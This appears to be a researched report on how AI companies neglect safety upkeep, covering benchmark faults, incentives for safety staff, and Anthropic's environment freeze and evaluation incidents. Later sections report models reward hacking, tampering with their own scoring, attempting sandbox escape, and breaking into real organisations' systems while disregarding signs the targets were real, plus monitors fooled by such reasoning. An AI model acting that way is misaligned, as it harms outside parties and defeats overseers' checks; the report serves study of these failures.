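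A presidential commission concluded that NASA's managers had broken the agency's own rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes starting with the same belief and giving it up after finding in NASA's records that many of the supposed violations followed the rules. For example, a manager had "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters before each of the remaining flights in the year before the Challenger disaster. The commission thought the manager had ignored the constraint, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review.

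When shuttle flights returned with damaged O-rings, engineers repeatedly treated the damage as a sign of danger, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. The first decision set a numerical standard for damage, and it became a precedent when the next flight returned safely. Over nearly a decade, managers and engineers accepted more and more erosion. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated exceptions that do not end in disaster become the accepted standard. Vaughan later found the same gradual pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had for years been getting used to foam breaking off and hitting the vehicle.

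Other problems also took attention away from the damage. One booster manager told Vaughan that the parachutes took up far more time than the O-rings, because if the parachutes failed the boosters sank and NASA lost money, while O-ring erosion had no serious economic consequences. In the formal reviews before each launch, engineers' day-long arguments had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top level.

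A safe return is weak evidence that a risk is small. Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Even if Feynman was right, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, so their success did little to show which estimate was better. The O-ring damage on earlier flights was more informative. Feynman pointed out that the O-rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

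The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it excuses the people who decided to launch Challenger. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) objects to calling the launch a mistake that the organisation's culture made almost inevitable. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold, but four Thiokol managers overruled them. NASA's middle managers did not tell their superiors about the dispute, and those superiors later testified that they would have stopped the launch had they known. Allinson argues that the managers chose to act as they did, and that following procedure does not excuse them when seven lives were at risk.

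Allinson says that the engineers opposed the launch unanimously, but Vaughan, who reconstructed the call from interviews with all 34 participants, found that seven of the 15 working engineers opposed it. Meiksins (1997), a more sympathetic critic, finds most of Vaughan's argument persuasive in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, but says that proving people followed the rules doesn't prove that they acted in good faith. Meiksins adds that Vaughan had limited access to what went on inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the documents suggest. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets."

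The criticism is convincing about the final evening, when particular managers heard a specific warning and overruled it, but less so about the years before, when engineers and managers agreed on each small step. Even in those years, somebody had set the budgets and the launch schedule. Dekker and Nyce (2013) similarly argue in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* that safety research in general pays too little attention to who has the power to decide.

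The disagreement affects which incentives are likely to work. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that once a deviation seems normal, the threat of punishment stops working, because people don't think they are doing anything wrong. If Allinson is right, holding named managers accountable for such decisions should change what they decide.

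### What to expect in an AI company

AI companies change their models and tests every few months, and Repenning and Sterman note that improvements last less long where products and people change quickly. If the weekly loss of capability in the invented example were 5% instead of 2%, output would stay above its old level for only about four weeks after upkeep stopped. An AI company should therefore need more upkeep than a refinery to keep its capability from falling, and each repair should help for less time.

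Faster decay should make the mistake easier to notice, because it shortens the delay that leads managers to draw the wrong lesson, but only if the decay affects something they watch. Unlike a neglected pump, which eventually stops, a neglected safety test still produces a score, and if the fault makes the model look harmless, the release goes ahead on time. Managers should notice neglect fairly soon when it slows their own engineers, who have to rerun unreliable tests and check the results by hand. When the neglect mainly endangers outsiders, managers may see no fall in output until there is an incident.

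Companies that develop several models at once should have more trouble. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* presents a formal model of organisations that run several projects together. It concludes that firefighting, or constantly rescuing projects in trouble, can sustain itself, and that such organisations are far more prone to it than managers and researchers realised. In an AI company, staff who are still repairing tests for one model at its release date have less time to prepare tests for the next. If the theory is right, the list of known gaps should grow from one release to the next instead of shrinking in the quieter months between them.

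Normalisation of deviance, by contrast, predicts that an exception made for one release will become the starting point for the next. Suppose a company releases a model although the test for its hacking ability is broken, and nothing bad happens. The next team can point to that release as a precedent. It would be a worse precedent than a shuttle flight, because the new model is probably better at hacking than the old one, whereas each shuttle flew with much the same boosters. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay in which Johann Rehberger applies the idea to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. Willison worries that nobody will care about this weakness until it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

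When a company restores upkeep, its visible output should fall first. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features, and that it also paused some training environments. This fits the prediction but shows only the first half of the pattern, and Anthropic was responding to incidents. The Lima refinery's costs were higher for six months. An AI company might release two models in that time, so a manager who funded a large backlog of repairs might have to defend the decision through both launches before it produced any visible benefit.

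## Do AI companies reward this work less than other work?

The multitask model and the capability trap both predict that companies will reward staff less for upkeep than for new products. Most of the evidence on whether this happens in AI companies comes from studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. It is broader than routine safety work because it includes new tools and research, but it also covers much of the testing, documenting and data checking that upkeep consists of.

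Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 of these studies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people working in industry, with a cut-off of August 2025. Two members of the team took notes on each paper, and the whole team helped group the notes into themes.

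More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are understaffed because managers assign engineers to building models first. They usually work within timelines and budgets that product teams set, which leaves time for only a superficial check. Leaders often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. In several studies, practitioners said colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose projects with more resources. Startups seem to have the most trouble, since they are struggling to survive and seldom have a dedicated team.

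These findings, which are mostly about staff, time and money, suggest that companies invest less in this work. That doesn't necessarily mean the people who do it lose pay or promotions, since a company can understaff a team and still pay its members well.

The 120 studies are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers mostly talked to people who do this work or care about it, and employees in almost any job will say that it needs more people and more time. Showing that responsible AI loses out more than, say, customer support would require comparing the two, ideally using pay and promotion records. Still, many separate research teams have heard the same complaint since 2019, in companies of different sizes and industries, so it is unlikely to be limited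 to a few unlucky teams.

It is less clear how far the findings apply to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the studies looked at older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict which customers will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues think it is unclear whether the results apply to general-purpose models, and they ask researchers to study the leading laboratories directly. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the studies are a poor guide to Chinese developers. The reviewers are also partly insiders, since all of them have published studies of this kind and five of the nine work at Microsoft.

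### What has improved

Responsible AI work used to depend on individual enthusiasts. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness in their jobs. Those who had done so were often acting after a public scandal or because of an informal chat with a colleague. Studies since 2023 describe specialists with their own testing procedures. Companies have created dedicated roles for engineers, designers and policy staff, and some have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. Practitioners once unaware of the free software for measuring bias now adapt it to their own products.

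Part of this change could come from researchers interviewing different people. One study avoids this problem because the researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously than before.

Documentation is the improvement closest to routine safety work, because somebody has to keep it up to date. Studies up to 2022 found that many teams did not document this work at all, and that companies rarely rewarded those who did. Two later studies found that good documentation of continuing model evaluations counted towards some practitioners' performance indicators. According to Deng and colleagues, this kept people at a laborious task. These findings are the best evidence in the review that a company can reward upkeep and that people respond.

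In the multitask model's terms, the companies turned an unmeasured task into a measured one. But a team can meet a performance indicator for documents by producing documents that nobody uses to fix a fault. Practitioners in other recent studies worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise. They also report that nobody is clearly responsible for documentation and that it falls behind when models change quickly.

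### Does promotion depend on shipping?

Product managers decide much of what a software team works on day to day. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, wanted a promotion but said that getting one required releasing a product, because promotions and rewards "are very tied to shipping stuff". Other interviewees often described a conflict between results a company can measure now and harms it might prevent later.

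Jae's remark fits Google engineers' accounts of how promotion works there, but it is one person's description of one workplace. The survey asked what made it difficult to use generative AI responsibly, not how companies decide promotions. Of its respondents, 37% chose a lack of incentives, 46% chose a lack of resources or tools, and 77% chose a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like, which better rewards would not fix.

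Some interviewees had done nothing because they assumed another team had dealt with the problem. One, called Peter, described a long bureaucratic process before any release and concluded, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". This assumption was more common in large organisations with specialised teams. A known gap can stay open in the same way if each team believes another is responsible for it.

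About 80% of the survey respondents had taken at least one responsible AI measure, so people do some of this work without a reward. Which measures they take depends on how much effort, money and approval each one requires. The most common, at 47%, was protecting private data, which one person can do without permission. Only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Those jobs take a team, a budget and often a manager who will accept a delay.

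Smith and colleagues then found that respondents who reported clear incentives at work were more likely to have taken six of the eight measures compared, including audits and adversarial testing. The two exceptions were protecting privacy and making systems more transparent, both of which individuals can do with little effort. Committed leadership and a written policy were each linked to all eight.

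A company policy on generative AI had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of adversarial testing by about 14. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean testing was 14 times as likely. If 3% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, odds 14 times as high would mean about 31% of people with one did, roughly ten times the share. The estimate is imprecise because only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing.

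The comparison can't show that incentives cause the behaviour. Each respondent reported both the incentives and the behaviour, and a careful company may write policies, reward staff and run audits together. The respondents also had quite different jobs from the engineers who maintain safety tests. About half were product managers, nearly a quarter worked in product marketing, and many were in industries such as manufacturing and retail, where they may have used AI without building it.

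### Who does the work when nobody pays for it?

The best-known evidence of unpaid work comes from interviews that Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) conducted in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. They spoke to 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects at 19 organisations. Eleven did so as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and fourteen worked on their projects alone.

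One interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. Others said their companies' reviews did not count it at all. Some volunteers risked their careers by taking it on. At several companies, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

Two other complaints help explain why repairs in particular bring little reward. Interviewees said that their organisations rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not the problem needed them, and most good repairs are simple. Researchers who work on a fault in a product may also be unable to publish the result, because it is too specific to interest other researchers or because the data are private, and they then get no credit as either engineers or academics.

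Rakova and colleagues found some of their interviewees through recommendations from earlier ones, which tends to produce people who know and agree with one another. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how common volunteering was even in 2019, and the dedicated roles that later studies describe have probably made volunteering less common since. The interviews are better evidence of how volunteering worked.

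If a company relies on volunteers, the same people may volunteer repeatedly. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, a set of laboratory experiments with incentives much like those around a neglected repair. Everyone in a small group gained if one member volunteered, but the volunteer gained least, so each person preferred that someone else do it.

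In mixed groups, women volunteered more often than men. In single-sex groups, men volunteered about as often as women, so the difference seems to come from what people expect of women rather than from women liking the task more. When another participant could ask someone to volunteer, women were asked more often and were more likely to agree. These were brief encounters over small sums of money, and colleagues who work together for years may share the work more fairly or less fairly than these participants did. But when a manager asks "can somebody fix this test?", the same few people may keep doing the work, and their careers may suffer.

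### How many people work on safety?

In a March 2026 column, which Mint reprinted, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist tried to count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would not give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. The firm's software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages, and identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3% of the more than 11,000 employees.

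OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic replied that the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing risks, because safety is part of all its key teams and not the job of one department. Google DeepMind also said people across the company contributed. xAI did not reply.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai could easily have missed employees with vague job titles and no public profile, but it also deliberately counted generously, including temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report faults). Even if the true number were three times the estimate, it would be only about 10% of the workforce.

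For routine safety work, the bigger problem is what the count includes. A researcher who publishes papers on interpretability would be counted, while a product engineer who spends every Friday repairing graders probably would not, so Anthropic's objection is fair. But when safety was spread across every team, Smith and colleagues' interviewees assumed that somebody else was handling it. Whether this arrangement works depends on whether each team has a named person with time for the job, which a headcount doesn't measure.

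A team's size is a poor measure of its standing, so a small team is not necessarily badly rewarded. According to the same column, about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. The company has about 4,000 employees.

### What departing staff say

Several people who led safety work have left the leading companies and criticised them in public. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and complained that product launches had pushed safety aside (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By the summer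 of 2026, Gizmodo had listed two dissolved alignment teams and a series of departing safety leaders.

A wave of resignations suggests that something is wrong, but the problem may not be the rewards. Experienced AI researchers can get excellent offers elsewhere, and some leave to start competitors. The number who left is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people left the rest of the company over the same months.

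Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026), which is an objection to a business model. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left the same month and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", a complaint too general to count as evidence about any particular kind of work.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. Robinson resigned in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. The essay criticises OpenAI for relying on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening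 its safeguards as problems appear. Robinson thinks this approach made the company successful but has become too dangerous, and wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

Robinson thinks the trouble is that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", much like the firefighting that Repenning and Sterman describe. Robinson does not blame lazy or uncaring staff, and writes in the essay, "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt an obligation to stay and push for change, but thought the pace made it next to impossible.

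The essay's explanation is culture, though, not pay or promotion. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes Robinson as saying "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". The two explanations overlap, because people learn what a company values partly by watching whom it promotes. But if Robinson is right that the confidence of successful people is the main obstacle, a bonus for repairing tests would not remove it.

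OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. It also said that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The answer does not cover how the company treats the employee who maintains the monitoring.

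People who write about resigning are not a random sample of employees, since satisfied employees seldom write essays about leaving. Those who stay aren't a fair sample either, because they have careers to protect and may hold shares worth millions of dollars. Documents that staff wrote at the time, before anybody knew how events would turn out, are more useful evidence. One example is the two OpenAI employees' exchange with executives about missing monitoring, which concerns a specific known gap, while essays about culture are more general.

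### Are there companies that reward it?

Some evidence suggests otherwise. A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed worked at organisations that had begun to reward internal education and taking risks for the public good. Anthropic advertised a salary of at least $310,000 for an incident response manager, which shows that a leading company will pay a lot for someone to run a safety process every day. Anthropic also has dedicated evaluation teams, so some of its staff don't have to choose between repairing tests and building features.

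These examples concern people whose job is safety. They leave out the product engineer who notices a broken grader but has a launch soon. Google's handbook for its service engineers, which describes a limited reward for "grunge", comes closest to covering that case. Salary offers reflect how scarce a skill is and how badly the company needs to fill the post, but they do not show who gets promoted afterwards. Deng and colleagues found that specialised responsible AI roles, particularly those in design and policy, often had little job security.

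Public examples of engineers at leading AI companies being promoted for maintenance work, such as keeping tests in order, are hard to find. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because promotion decisions are confidential and companies have little reason to announce them.

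## Why do safety tests decay, and what happens when repairs fall behind?

A test for an AI model is mostly a set of files, and it can get worse even if those files stay the same for years, because the models, the public internet and the software around the test keep changing. Many faults are also there from the start, but nobody notices them until models improve.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and mistakes in the instructions or scoring make 16 of them impossible. A weak model passes 30 tasks and fails 70. Fewer than a quarter of its failures come from the impossible tasks, so someone who checks a failure at random will usually find that the model was at fault. A much better model passes 80 and fails 20, and four in five of its failures come from the impossible tasks. The test hasn't changed, but it barely distinguishes a good model from a better one.

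OpenAI was in roughly this position with SWE-bench Verified, a public test of 500 programming tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, had serious faults. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The audit left out the other 362 tasks. Few of those can be impossible, since o3 solved them reliably, but some may be too easy to pass.

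### How a working test goes bad

Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts from a bug report that a software project has already resolved. The model sees the report and the old code and has to write a fix. The grader then runs the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their fix, and most of the benchmark's faults come from this step. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three, so models that fixed only the described bug failed.

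The programmers who wrote those tests wanted to check one particular change, which they had often discussed at length with each other, and had no reason to allow for every other solution.

A test question can also contain an error. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, some of which would take a researcher several days. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, found a wording error in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, which differed from the intended problem, according to the change notes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

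Leaks usually make a model look better than it is. The projects behind SWE-bench Verified are public, and many developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had a model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that appeared in the software's release notes but not in the task description. A leak can therefore hide a broken task, because a model that remembers the official answer passes where a model working only from the description would fail.

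Keeping the questions private helps only partly. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI has the solutions to some of the problems because it funded the test, so Epoch can look for leaks by comparing the model's results on those problems with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch has kept to itself. In the lower three tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no sign of a leak, though with so few hard problems it could easily miss one.

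Some tests become too easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks that OpenAI recommended as the replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. If so, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the grader required.

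The software and settings used to run a test also change over time. Some tasks in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the version of the Python programming language or whether the computer ran Linux or Windows. Epoch gave FrontierMath a new version number in January 2026 when it upgraded the software that runs the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes using the same set-up for all models so that the comparison is fair. Somebody has to keep such a set-up unchanged, or at least record any changes.

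When the model is an agent that can act on a computer, a broken test can be dangerous as well as inaccurate. Anthropic warns in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to go outside the permitted limits. Routine checks that a task can be solved are therefore also a safety precaution for these agents.

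### Who finds the errors, and who repairs them?

OpenAI had already cleaned SWE-bench, which was released in 2023, once before. In 2024 it worked with software engineers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three of them independently reviewing each one, and kept 500 for the Verified version. The remaining faults stayed in the test for about 18 months, from August 2024 to February 2026, while companies quoted the scores in their release announcements. OpenAI also organised the second audit, then stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

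OpenAI may have had a commercial reason as well. The Decoder points out that a contaminated test can make rivals look better, especially those with open-source models. That could explain the timing, but it doesn't undermine the findings, since OpenAI published examples that anyone can check against the public code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and critics objected the next day. One outsider audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the test's maintainers, who did not reply. The ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped the test after finding that some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI then did its own audit and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making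 it.

In that audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. OpenAI says such flaws are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago, because models can read instructions, tests and failed attempts in bulk. But the 286 tasks took 1,430 human reviews, and no one reviewed any faulty tasks that the filter missed.

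OpenAI did not repair SWE-Bench Pro, and asked others to build better tests. One would expect this from a company weighing its own gains, because it would pay for the whole repair of a public test, and the repaired test would help every competitor.

Epoch AI did repair its test. Its reputation depends on the quality of its measurements, so it probably gains more from a repair than any single model developer would. At first it fixed errors one at a time. For example, after correcting the wording of one problem, it re-ran every model that had scored over 10% on the hardest tier and adjusted their scores. Then on 11 May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A version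 of the public sample dates from February 2025, so some of the errors had probably gone uncorrected for more than a year.

Researchers have also rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of 2,500 expert-level questions. They could confirm only 668 as written, corrected 1,143, and listed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30–40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors.

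| Test | Who checked it | Share with faults | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks checked | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | About 30% of 731 tasks | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 42% of 350 problems | Epoch corrected or removed them |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Independent researchers | 46% of 2,500 questions, with another 28% uncertain | The researchers released a corrected version |
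| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan and colleagues | 31% of 89 tasks | The researchers worked out repairs |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the auditors looked for different faults and OpenAI chose to check tasks that a model had failed. But they are consistent with the audit by Wang and colleagues, which found critical issues in more than a quarter of tasks. All of these tests are well known, and several outside groups have an interest in finding mistakes in them. Often only a company's own staff can check its private safety tests, so faults in those tests may well last longer, although private questions are also less likely to leak.

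### The April freeze at Anthropic

A fault in a training environment can do more damage than a fault in an evaluation because the model learns from its score. If cheating is the easiest way to score well, the model learns to cheat. Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to reward hacking. Anthropic says it has improved its monitoring with each generation since, moving from a handful of automated detectors to an automated review of every environment before and during training.

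In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers, which earned a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company went back to a version from before these behaviors appeared and changed the training environments.

By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Software could flag suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults began to arrive faster than staff could remove or fix them. If teams build 100 environments a week and reviewers can clear 80, 200 are waiting after ten weeks. Stopping all building for four weeks gives reviewers time to clear the queue, but once building resumes at the old pace, the queue grows by 20 a week again unless the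 company has made reviewing faster or faults rarer.

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in a fraction of its runs. It tries hard to avoid this, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning. While tracing the mistake to several wrong settings, the company found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

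In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments used to train its production models for roughly a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, and rewards and environments now had to follow an agreed specification. Each environment's owners used the pause to test and fix it. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, which every repaired environment had to pass before returning to training.

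During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. This is lower than the error rates in the public tests, but the environments had already been through the company's earlier checks, and the detectors still missed some faults.

In other cases, Anthropic found, monitors correctly flagged flawed environments but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This mistake is easy to make when most warnings are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor catches 90 of those but also flags 180 sound ones. Two-thirds of its warnings are false, so a reviewer who dismisses them all will usually be right. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate, which suggests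 that it sees a problem with both the reviews and the monitors.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found to be exploitable, to see what effect flawed environments would have. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, tampered with its own scoring, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about how much harm a few of them do when mixed in with thousands of sound ones, which is the situation maintainers face.

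Another effort began in early April, when Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. For this effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. When the effort began, Anthropic did not yet know about the break-ins described below, so the move was not a reaction to them.

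Because of the effort, Anthropic's own computing clusters now block outgoing connections by default. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. That same spring, Claude was reaching the internet from test environments that a partner had built.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests and stopped running them. On 24 July it identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It told the testing partner and the organisations on 27 July, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed had led to the break-ins.

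In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew about the connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

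Anthropic lists several missing checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Nobody carefully verified every route to the internet before the tests began or monitored the logs in real time, and neither company reviewed the records thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic relied mostly on the environment's settings, so one wrong setting was enough to cause an incident.

The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Sampling works well for common faults but often misses rare ones. A sample of one transcript in ten would have had a 53% chance of missing all six runs. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would have needed to sample nearly 40% of the transcripts, and the review would still have had to detect the fault.

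The first full search, in July, wasn't complete either, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

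Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since Claude kept saying that it believed the targets were part of the simulation. After a longer analysis, the company concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the wrong setting exposed a fault in the models that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

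Monitors also have gaps. When Anthropic ran its newer tools on the old transcripts, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which check a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

Many of the repairs were simple. Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation, state which systems are off limits, confirm that each challenge can be solved, and monitor runs continuously. But not every incident that summer came from a wrong setting. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately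 given it internet access.

### Neglect, overload or oversight?

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which chose what to disclose. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks from September, but as of early December METR does not appear to have published its findings.

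METR's other work on Anthropic doesn't settle the matter. October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

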